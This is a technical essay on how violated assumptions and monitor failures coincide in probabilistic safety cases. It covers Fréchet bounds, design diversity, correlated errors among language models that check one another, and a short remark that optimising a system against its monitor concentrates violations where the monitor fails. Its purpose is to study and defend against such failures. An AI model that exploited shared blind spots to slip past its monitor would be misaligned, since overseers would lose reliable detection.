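# Dependence between assumptions and runtime monitors in probabilistic safety cases

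## Safety cases, assumptions, monitors and the missing joint distribution

A safety case, often called an assurance case, is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence includes hazard analyses, inspection reports and test results, and the argument explains how each item bears on safety.

The argument is a tree with a claim at the top, a statement the argument must establish, such as "this vehicle will not hit an obstacle". Subclaims support the claim, and evidence supports the subclaims. Often there is also a sideclaim, a condition under which the support is valid. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test campaign. The testing is sound if the means of judging test results is sound, the procedure is sound and the tested software is the actual software, provided that nothing else could have spoiled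 the testing. This last condition is the sideclaim, and it needs its own evidence.

A probabilistic safety case gives each claim in the tree a confidence, which is the probability that the claim is true, and a doubt, which is one minus that probability. Engineers can often find a number for each part alone, such as how often a sensor exceeds its error limit or how often an alarm fails to sound. Confidence in the top claim also depends on how often these failures happen together, and engineers usually have no number for that.

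### How assumptions enter

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, uses the example of an unmanned vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. One neural network detects obstacles in images from a forward sonar. Another uses a side sonar to estimate the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipeline, and a neural controller turns their outputs into commands. The engineers built a mathematical model of the vehicle and ran a reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach and checks that the set contains no unsafe states.

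The network that reads the side sonar was too complex to include in the model, so the engineers assumed that its readings are always within a fixed error of the true values and verified the controller under that assumption. If the error is larger, the proof no longer applies, though the vehicle may still be safe.

An assumption, then, is a condition on the system or its surroundings that the safety argument takes as given. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write its role as an implication:

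$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ is the data and other material from design time, $w$ is the real machine, $e$ is the conditions it meets, and $u$ is all four together. The sign $\models$ means "satisfies". $\hat{G}$ is the guarantee about the model, $G$ is the guarantee about the real machine, and $A$ is the assumption under which $\hat{G}$ implies $G$. Their survey extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels they gave these assumptions, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%. A limit on sonar error belongs to the sensing and perception group, and an assumption has to be written down before anyone builds a monitor for it.

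A violation, the event that an assumption is false in operation, is not necessarily an accident. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) found that a similar underwater vehicle in simulation still had a 6% chance of staying safe when its assumptions failed, and a simulated car that has to climb a hill had an 18% chance.

### What a runtime monitor adds

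A runtime monitor is a component that estimates during operation whether an assumption still holds. When it raises an alarm, the vehicle can switch to a backup controller or ask a human for help. The monitor can rarely check the assumption directly. For example, nothing on board measures the true distance to the pipeline, so the monitor must infer from imperfect readings whether those readings are too inaccurate. Its output may be a verdict alone or a probability. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, notes that runtime monitoring typically gives only the verdict.

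Monitors fail too. A monitor failure is the state in which a monitor would not flag a violation if one occurred, and as long as no violation occurs the state can go unnoticed. A missed violation is a violation that occurs while its monitor is in failure. With $V$ for the violation and $F$ for the monitor failure,

$$P(\text{missed violation}) = P(V \cap F) = P(V)\,P(F \mid V).$$

The last factor is a conditional probability: the chance that the monitor is in failure, given that a violation is happening.

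Some assumptions are numbers, and checking them takes years instead of seconds. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, treat handbook failure rates as assumptions of this kind. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that must not lose its ability to detect obstacles while moving. They combine the handbook rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that lead to a hazard, and get $7.36 \times 10^{-8}$ for this hazard, against a limit of $10^{-7}$. For each component, they work out how far its rate could rise, with the others unchanged, before the total exceeds the limit. For the critical components, they record this maximum rate in a safety contract, which links to the fault tree and the matching claim in the safety case. During operation, software divides the number of dangerous failures by the accumulated running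 hours and marks the contract as broken when the observed rate reaches the maximum. Engineers then reopen the parts of the safety case that the contract refers to.

Such low failure rates limit what such a contract can do. The vehicle's control system has a handbook rate of $4 \times 10^{-13}$ failures per hour and a ceiling of $3.41 \times 10^{-12}$. Even at the ceiling, one failure would take about 33 million years of running time on average. In practice, the first recorded failure breaks the contract, and no realistic period without failures can confirm the handbook rate. Dangerous failures that the diagnostics do not detect are counted only if somebody finds them and enters them manually.

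### Two tables with the same margins

The probability of one event taken alone is its marginal probability. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the events. For two events there are four combinations, and a small table holds them all. Suppose, for illustration, that over 10,000 missions the sonar error exceeds its limit in 100 and the monitor is in failure in 500. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the monitor is in failure during 5% of the violations, as it is at any other time:

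| Independent | Monitor in failure | Monitor working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Now suppose that whatever upsets the sonar tends to upset the monitor as well:

| Dependent | Monitor in failure | Monitor working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No violation | 440 | 9,460 | 9,900 |
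| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The totals are the same, but there are twelve times as many missed violations. The two events are positively dependent, meaning they occur together more often than the product of their marginal probabilities. Any number from 0 to 100 in the first cell would fit the same totals, and the ends of that range are the Fréchet bounds. The marginals leave much more of the joint distribution undetermined as assumptions and monitors are added. Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions for the pipeline mission. With one monitor for each, there are twelve events, and their joint distribution has 4,095 free parameters, while the marginals supply twelve constraints.

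The factory vehicle shows how much the hazard estimate can depend on that first cell. The fault tree multiplies the failure probabilities of the vehicle's two laser scanners, so the pair adds only about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ to the hazard, and other components account for almost all of the total. Jaradat and Punnekkat assume that the tree contains every common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several parts fail together, but it contains none for the scanners. On their figures, the hazard would exceed its limit if roughly 1.5% of one scanner's failures also disabled the other. A contract on each scanner's own failure rate would not reveal this dependence, because the marginal rates would look the same.

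### Where dependence arises

Assumptions can fail together. In the underwater mission, murky water blurs the sonar image, and the obstacle detector may then report obstacles that are not there, miss real ones, and give meaningless distances, which violates three of the six assumptions at once. This clustering can help when the argument requires every assumption to hold. For example, if two assumptions each fail in 100 of 10,000 missions, both hold in 9,801 missions when the failures are independent and in 9,900 when they always coincide. Clustering hurts when only one of the assumptions has to hold, as with a pair of redundant sensors.

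Monitors can also fail together, which matters most when one is meant to catch what another misses. In the 2021 underwater simulations, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a position the verification covered, and the other tested whether its recent behaviour fitted a model of its dynamics. Both relied on that model and on the same observations, so an error in the model could make both monitors wrong.

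A monitor can also depend on the assumption it checks. A wiring fault that starts a fire may cut the power to the smoke alarm. Under water, the silt that pushes the sonar error over its limit also degrades the readings the monitor needs to detect the problem. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that advanced safety monitors rely on the same models of dynamics and perception that the engineers are trying to validate, which creates a less visible dependence. Any such dependence directly affects $P(F \mid V)$, and showing that two monitors are independent of each other does not rule it out.

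### Miss rates on injected faults

Engineers would need many real violations to measure $P(F \mid V)$ directly, so they usually induce violations instead. In the underwater simulations, Ruchkin and colleagues gave each run a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which limits how fast the vehicle can turn and violates the assumption about its dynamics. This produces many violations, but only of the kind the experimenters chose.

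Real violations occur in the conditions that led to them, whereas an injected fault usually occurs in otherwise good conditions, with clear water and a healthy monitor. The miss rate measured with injected faults may therefore be closer to the marginal $P(F)$ than to the conditional probability the argument needs. The mix of faults can also differ between testing and operation. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of stuck fins and 40% of blurred images. On a test set with nine stuck fins for every blurred image, it misses 5.8% of faults overall. If the two faults are equally common at sea, it misses 21%.

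An experiment with a small racing car gives some evidence on how well injected faults imitate real ones. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural controllers that steer by LiDAR, a laser range scanner. They tested twelve in a real hallway and verified seven of those. Their model left out reflections, which make a wall look like open space. The twelve controllers avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, and in 76 of 120 with the surfaces uncovered. Controllers from one of the two training algorithms accounted for nearly all of the drop, going from 54 safe runs in 60 to 22, while the others went from 55 to 54.

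The team then injected the fault in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. The simulation correctly identified the fragile controllers, but its safety rates only roughly matched the real ones. One controller stayed safe in 24% of simulated runs and none of its ten real runs in the hallway, while another stayed safe in 51% of simulated runs and four of ten real ones. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because a controller with a true safety rate of 24% would crash in all ten runs about 6% of the time. The comparison also measures crashes, not missed alarms.

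Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) returned to the LiDAR data from this car in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They separate noise that varies smoothly, such as blur, from noise that changes abruptly, such as reflected rays. A generative model learns blur easily but cannot reproduce reflections perfectly. Their experiments suggest that the abrupt noise disturbs the controller most, so the faults that are easiest to inject may matter least.

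### Frequencies and degrees of belief

So far, "probability" has meant a share of missions, but safety cases also use the word for an assessor's judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this subjective probability as a human judgement of likelihood, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. A probability output by a monitor is similarly an estimate, and one can compare it with observed frequencies. The monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match those frequencies, and conservative if they never exceed them.

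Two events can be independent in the world while an assessor's beliefs about their rates are dependent. Both scanners on the factory vehicle take their failure rate from the same generic figure. If that figure is wrong, it is probably wrong for both. Suppose the scanners fail independently once their common failure probability $q$ is known. This is conditional independence: independence of two events once a third fact is known. The assessor does not know $q$, and thinks 0.001 and 0.019 equally likely. The average is 0.01, and squaring it gives 0.0001 for a double failure. But a double failure has probability 0.000001 in the good case and 0.000361 in the bad one, which averages to 0.000181, nearly twice as much. In general

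$$E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q),$$

so any uncertainty about a shared rate raises the probability of double failure that the assessor ought to state. Nothing physical connects the scanners here. More testing of one scanner would narrow the belief about both, whereas it would do nothing about a splash of mud that covers the two of them.

### Why the joint distribution is usually unknown

Violations are rare. At the rates in the two tables, we would expect about two real violations in 194 missions, the number of underwater runs in the 2021 study. Collecting a hundred, enough to easily tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 60%, would take about 10,000 missions.

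Teams also test parts separately. Ruchkin and colleagues say that each monitor should ideally have its own calibration data, without samples from the other monitors, so that engineers can develop and tune each one independently. This is sensible, but a team that works this way never records how two monitors behave on the same mission. Ruchkin and colleagues' theory therefore neither assumes a joint distribution nor estimates one.

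Conditions also change, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that designers cannot completely anticipate the environments a learning-enabled system will meet. The system itself may change too. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) warn in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that a component that keeps learning in operation can invalidate a safety case that assessors have already accepted.

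A joint distribution from one place may be wrong in another even if every component stays the same. Suppose a violation has probability 0.1% in clear water and 9.1% in murky water, a monitor failure has probability 1% in clear water and 41% in murky water, and the two are independent within each kind of water. If one mission in ten meets murky water, the marginals are 1% and 5%, as in the tables, and about 37 missions in 10,000 contain a missed violation. On a coast where two missions in ten meet murky water, about 75 in 10,000 do.

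## Why violated assumptions and monitor failures coincide

In the example of clear and murky water, the sonar violation and the monitor failure were independent within each kind of water, but over all missions they occurred together at about seven times the product of their individual rates. The general form of this result comes from research on redundant software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written to the same specification by separate teams need not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Engineers therefore cannot assume, as they had hoped, that the probability of the programs failing together is the product of their individual failure probabilities.

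### Situations of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ comes up in use. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability

$$E[\theta] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x).$$

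Two teams working without contact amount to two independent draws from this population. On a particular input, the failure of one program tells us nothing about the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The last step uses the definition of variance. It is the same identity used for the two laser scanners, but here the variance comes from differences between inputs, and testing cannot remove it.

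Suppose the inputs are situations, and each part has a 0.1 chance of failing in the 10% of situations that are difficult and no chance of failing in the rest. Each part then fails with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ overall, so independence would give a joint failure probability of 0.0001. But joint failures occur only in the difficult situations, where their probability is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Their overall probability is therefore $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, ten times the independent figure. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance of the failure chance across situations. If one part has failed, the situation must be difficult, so the chance that the other part fails too rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

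If all failures are spread evenly over a share $w$ of situations, and each part fails with overall probability $p$, the probability that both fail together is $p^2/w$. With $p = 0.01$ and failures confined to 1% of situations, this probability is 0.01, because both parts fail in every difficult situation and the second part adds nothing. Good average reliability is therefore no evidence of independence. Eckhardt and Lee prove that independence requires $\theta$ to be the same for every input, apart from inputs that never arise, and they consider this unlikely in most applications.

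They also calculated how much the variance reduces the benefit of majority voting. They had no data on $\theta$, so they made up a plausible distribution in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most 10% of programs fail on any of the others. A single program fails with probability $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Getting a majority vote's failure probability below $10^{-9}$ would take five programs if they failed independently, but takes seventeen under their model. On inputs where more than half the population of programs fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

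### When different methods help

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

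The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too. If they tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Even with a positive covariance, mixing methods has some benefit. The square $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, so

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right),$$

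and a mixed pair fails jointly no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. It may still do worse than the AA pair alone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a manager who picks method B because its errors are very different from those of A. If B's programs are much less reliable, they may fail often enough on A's difficult inputs to cancel the gain. The benefit also depends on the system needing only one working part. For a two-out-of-three vote, the same review notes, one can construct cases in which mixing equally reliable methods makes the system worse.

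### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known experimental test came from Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each and compared the results with those of a reference program they presumed correct. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that any reliability analysis must include dependent errors. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the work, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

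Redundancy still had benefits in the experiment. Knight and Leveson worked out how every possible two-out-of-three system would have performed, and on average these were ten times as reliable as the average single version. Some were considerably less reliable than some single versions, however, so the average is weak evidence about any one system. Littlewood and colleagues add that experiments with enough versions for statistical analysis often used students and toy problems. In an experiment with professional programmers and only two versions, the backup masked about 70% of the primary version's failures, which corresponds to a monitor miss rate of about 30%.

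Littlewood and Miller later calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from Knight and Leveson's data and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in another experiment with deliberately seeded errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any real project could supply. A safety case should therefore not assume a negative covariance, and it has no good grounds for assuming zero covariance.

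### An assumption and its monitor

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same mathematics to physical components, building on an earlier hardware model by Hughes. Its example is an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. A pump may fail today in conditions it survived yesterday, whereas a program always fails or always succeeds on a given input. Littlewood's model allows for this variation in physical components, so it suits sensors and monitors.

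An assumption and its monitor are different things, so the covariance form applies. Let $v(e)$ be the probability of a violation in conditions $e$, and $f(e)$ the probability that the monitor is in failure in those conditions. If the two are independent once $e$ is known, then

$$P(V \cap F) = E[v]\,E[f] + \mathrm{Cov}(v,f), \qquad P(F \mid V) = E[f] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,f)}{E[v]}.$$

Since $E[v]$ is usually small, dividing by it can turn a tiny covariance into a large rise in the miss rate.

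Consider a car whose safety argument assumes that its camera locates obstacles within a fixed error. Darkness makes the camera less accurate, and it also blinds a monitor that works from the same images. Suppose one trip in five is at night, and the assumption fails on 0.5% of daytime trips and 8% of night trips, which is 2% overall. The table compares three imaginary monitors, each in failure on 5% of all trips:

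| Monitor | In failure by day | In failure at night | Missed violations per 10,000 trips | $P(F \mid V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the camera images | 1% | 21% | 34 | 17% |
| Unaffected by light | 5% | 5% | 10 | 5% |
| Heat sensor, weak on warm days | 6% | 1% | 4 | 2% |

The heat sensor does best because its weak hours fall when the camera is strong.

The first row still underestimates missed violations because it uses the same probabilities for all night trips. Suppose half of the night trips are on lit roads, where violations and monitor failures each have a probability of 2%, and half are on unlit roads, where the probabilities are 14% and 40%. The night averages stay at 8% and 21%, but the missed violations rise from 34 to about 57 per 10,000 trips. Splitting conditions into classes accounts for dependence caused by differences between the classes, but not for dependence within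 each class. An engineer who claims independence "given the conditions" therefore has to say how finely the conditions are described.

### Shared data, models and design assumptions

Covariance can also come from how engineers build the parts. If the images used to train a perception network include few cyclists at dusk, the network will probably make errors on such scenes. A monitor trained on the same images has the same gap, even if its architecture is entirely different. Unlike darkness, which is easy to name and record, the difficult situation is then a region of the data that nobody has labelled, and it may not correspond to anything in a weather log.

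A monitor may also depend on the network itself. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) sorts monitors for learned components by whether they observe the network's inputs, outputs or intermediate layers. A simple output monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. But the paper notes that deep networks can be wrong with 100% confidence. Such a monitor raises no alarm for those errors. A monitor of intermediate layers has a similar problem if the network already represents an unfamiliar object as a familiar one. An input monitor avoids this dependence, though it may share the network's training data.

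Separate teams can share a mistaken specification. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important defence against errors in the requirements. Having channels measure different physical quantities makes the sensors less likely to fail together, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that it gives no assurance about design faults in the software that processes the measurements.

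Dependence can change when engineers retrain a component without changing its monitor. Suppose that a network violates its assumption on 100 of 10,000 missions. Its monitor catches 80 of these violations, all of one kind, and misses 20. Retraining removes 70 of the violations that the monitor would have caught and adds five that it misses. The network now causes 35 violations, about a third as many as before, but the monitor misses 25 of them. The monitor's miss rate has risen from 20% to 71%, and the monitored system is less safe because more violations go undetected.

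*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes two measures that show this effect. Safety gain compares the monitored system with the same system without a monitor, and residual hazard compares the monitored system with one whose predictions are always right. If every caught violation ends safely and every missed one causes harm, retraining in this example cuts the safety gain from 80 missions to 10 and raises the residual hazard from 20 to 25, even though tests of the network alone would show an improvement.

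### Language models that err together

Large language models make programs less work to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Developers also use one model to check another. Both practices rely on the models failing on different inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of these questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated relationship, but they agreed on 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. Pairs agreed more on their errors when both models were accurate. This may be because the questions that accurate models still get wrong have an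 especially tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. Either way, a developer who replaces both a system and its checker with better models should expect fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not reveal which one. Matching the best model is hard for a majority vote, because weaker models have equal votes and can overrule it. Still, the result shows that a majority can form around the wrong answer, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts for inputs that most of the population gets wrong.

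When models agree, their confidence may not show whether they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer, each with high confidence. The researchers tested whether this happened more often than chance would predict, allowing for each model's preference for particular answer positions. They had only 46 questions and call the analysis exploratory. One comparison was based on 12 jointly wrong answers and was not statistically significant.

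Studies that look only at questions both models got wrong don't measure how often both models fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that takes this frequency into account. The researchers run each model several times on each question and pair every run of one model with every run of the other. Among the pairs in which at least one run is wrong, they calculate the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This measure suits a monitor that compares answers, because two different wrong answers would still trigger its alarm. When a checker has to produce a correct answer of its own, every joint failure matters, whether or not the answers match.

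### An experiment with 18,000 missions

These studies compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) deliberately changed the model in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an unreviewed preprint from August 2026. They registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before generating the results. The preprint also contains a linear-programming certificate and a theorem on fitted dependence models.

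Each mission was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Agent A, a language model with instructions for its part of the task, handed its work to agent B. Fixed code then checked whether each agent had met its own requirements, so no language model acted as judge. Agent A always ran mistral-small-24b. Agent B ran the same model in 6,000 missions, the smaller ministral-8b from the same vendor in another 6,000, and gemma-3-12b-it from a different vendor in the last 6,000. The published counts give these figures:

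| Agent B | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | B fails when A fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97.2% | 131 |
| Different model and vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87.3% | 107 |

When the same model filled both roles, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of them. The odds ratio is the odds that B fails when A fails, divided by the odds that B fails when A succeeds. It equals 1 if the failures are independent. Unlike the 90.0% figure, it does not drop merely because one agent fails more often than the other.

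Changing the model cut the odds ratio by a factor of six or seven. The reduction was also significant in two further arrangements, where the agents worked side by side. The researchers had also predicted that changing the vendor would lower the ratio further, but that prediction failed. In the main experiment, the difference in log odds ratio was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. This result does not rule out a vendor effect, because the estimate was in the direction of weaker dependence in all three arrangements and significant in one, and each condition used only one model.

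The most relevant column for a monitor is the chance that B fails when A fails. It fell only from 92.0% to 87.3% with a model from another vendor, and it rose to 97.2% with ministral-8b, which failed on half of all missions. This is the trade-off that Littlewood and colleagues described, in which a checker with more distinctive errors can still miss more because it is weaker. The comparison with monitors is loose, however, because agent B had its own requirements to meet, and failing to meet them is not the same as failing to notice A's mistake.

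A bad handoff could also have caused B's failures directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues answer this with the two side-by-side arrangements, in which neither agent saw the other's output but their failures were still strongly associated, with odds ratios of about 18 or higher. They also tracked two agents that ran mistral-small-24b throughout while a third agent's model changed. The dependence between those two did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, which is good evidence that changing the model caused the reductions.

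The remaining dependence between different models may come largely from the tasks. The table pools counts for missions from six generators. If all the models failed nearly every mission from two generators and few from the others, the table could look like this even if the models had no special resemblance to each other. That would still be dependence of the kind Eckhardt and Lee describe, but its size would depend on the mixture of tasks.

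Two smaller tests used newer models as agent A, and their odds ratios were again high. With Grok 4.5, the reported rates imply that A failed on 33 of 1,901 missions and B failed on all 33. Since B received A's work, the handoff may explain some or all of these joint failures. With Meta's Muse Spark, 68% of the planned missions produced no usable output, and the rates imply a single failure by A among the remaining 635. These tests provide little evidence on whether more capable models share blind spots.

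Failures can coincide even when components don't share a language model. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues (2026) studied a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a calibrated meta-model on data about network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if errors were independent, and 57.2% of errors occurred while the agents agreed. The correlation coefficient was 0.612, but it depends on how often each component fails, so comparing it with the coefficients from the 18,000 missions does not show which system has the stronger dependence. A meta-model also typically takes other models' outputs as its input, which would build in some dependence.

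In all these experiments, the inputs were produced without regard to any monitor's weaknesses. But if training optimises a system against its monitor, or an attacker targets the monitor, violations become concentrated where the monitor fails. This raises the probability of joint failure towards its upper Fréchet bound.

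## Multiplying the probabilities, and bounding them when independence is in doubt

Engineers who know only the marginal probabilities usually multiply them, as Jaradat and Punnekkat did for the two laser scanners. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive if the events are positively dependent, and zero if they are independent. This formula always holds because it uses the covariance between the events themselves, whereas the similar formula for an assumption and its monitor required the two to be independent once the conditions were known. The formula can't be used to find the joint probability, because calculating the covariance requires that probability, but it does show whether the product is too high or too low.

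### The direction of the error

Write $\bar{A}$ for the event that $A$ does not happen. Then

$$P(\bar{A} \cap \bar{B}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B) + P(A \cap B) = P(\bar{A})\,P(\bar{B}) + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Positive dependence therefore adds the same amount, the covariance, to the probability that both events happen and to the probability that neither does. In the earlier example of two assumptions that each fail on 1% of missions, the covariance is 0.0099 if the failures always coincide. Adding it barely raises the probability that both assumptions hold, but makes the probability that both fail a hundred times higher.

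| The argument needs | Engineers multiply to get | Under positive dependence | Under negative dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assumption to hold | Probability that all hold | Product too low, which is safe | Product too high, which is unsafe |
| At least one protection to work | Probability that all fail | Product too low, which is unsafe | Product too high, which is safe |

The camera and the heat sensor from the previous section were weak at opposite times. That helps if the car needs only one of them to work. If the argument needs both to work, one or the other is weak on more trips than if they were independent, and multiplying their probabilities overstates the confidence.

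Sometimes an engineer knows the sign of the dependence but not its size. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give the example of components whose similar manufacturing and repair histories could only make their failures positively dependent. If two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ are positively dependent, the probability that both occur lies between $ab$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. When the events are the failures of two protections, the product $ab$ is therefore the lowest possible probability that both fail.

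A low correlation is little comfort when the events are rare. Ferson and colleagues give the joint probability for a correlation coefficient $r$ as

$$P(A \cap B) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a violation has probability 0.01 and a monitor failure has probability 0.05. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.0005. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 0.0027, more than five times as high. With these marginal probabilities the correlation cannot exceed 0.44, so 0.1 is stronger than it looks. Ferson and colleagues list the idea that small correlations can be "safely ignored" among the myths of risk analysis.

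With three or more events, testing each pair for independence is not enough. Suppose three protections each fail 1% of the time, and every pair fails together with probability 0.0001, as independence predicts. If the third always fails when the other two do, all three fail together with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.000001. It is also a mistake to infer that A and C are independent because A is independent of B and B of C, since A and C may still be strongly dependent. Ferson and colleagues have found this mistake in actual risk assessments.

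### The Fréchet bounds

The marginals do limit the joint probability. The event $A \cap B$ is part of $A$ and part of $B$, so its probability cannot exceed that of either. For the lower limit, the probability that at least one event happens is $a + b - P(A \cap B)$, and this cannot exceed 1. Rearranging gives $P(A \cap B) \ge a + b - 1$. Together,

$$\max(0,\, a + b - 1) \;\le\; P(A \cap B) \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

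The union contains both events, so it is at least as probable as the likelier one. It is most probable when the events overlap as little as possible:

$$\max(a, b) \;\le\; P(A \cup B) \;\le\; \min(1,\, a + b).$$

According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole knew at least the first of these results in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no narrower bounds are possible without information about the dependence.

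The totals from the underwater example allow both extremes. Violations and monitor failures overlap least when the monitor works during every violation:

| Least overlap | Monitor in failure | Monitor working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No violation | 500 | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

They overlap most when the monitor is in failure during every violation:

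| Most overlap | Monitor in failure | Monitor working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No violation | 400 | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The number of missions with no violation and a working monitor rises only from 9,400 to 9,500, while the monitor goes from missing no violations to missing all of them.

For $n$ events with probabilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the bounds become

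$$\max\Big(0,\, \sum a_i - (n-1)\Big) \le P(\text{all happen}) \le \min a_i,$$

$$\max a_i \le P(\text{at least one happens}) \le \min\Big(1,\, \sum a_i\Big).$$

A line of length 1 can show that these extremes are possible. The line represents all missions, and each event covers a segment as long as its probability. If every segment starts at the same point, the shorter ones lie inside the longer ones, and the overlap is as large as possible. If the segments' total length is at most 1, they can lie end to end, so that at most one event happens on any mission. If their total length exceeds 1, they fill the line and some must overlap.

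### The sum of doubts

A safety claim usually follows from several subclaims and sideclaims that must all be true. Call them $S_1, \dots, S_n$, and let $d_i$ be the doubt in $S_i$. The claim $C$ can be false only if at least one of them is false, so the upper bound on a union gives

$$1 - P(C) \;\le\; P(\bar{S}_1 \cup \dots \cup \bar{S}_n) \;\le\; d_1 + \dots + d_n.$$

The doubt in the claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its parts, a bound called the sum of doubts. The first relation is an inequality because a claim may be true even when one of its supports is false, as when the underwater vehicle stayed safe despite violated assumptions.

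*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) derives the product and the sum of doubts from the same conjunction. It states that the probability of the union equals the sum if the negated claims are mutually independent, but the correct condition is that they are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can be true at once. If two independent doubts are each 0.1, the probability of their union is 0.19, while their sum is 0.2.

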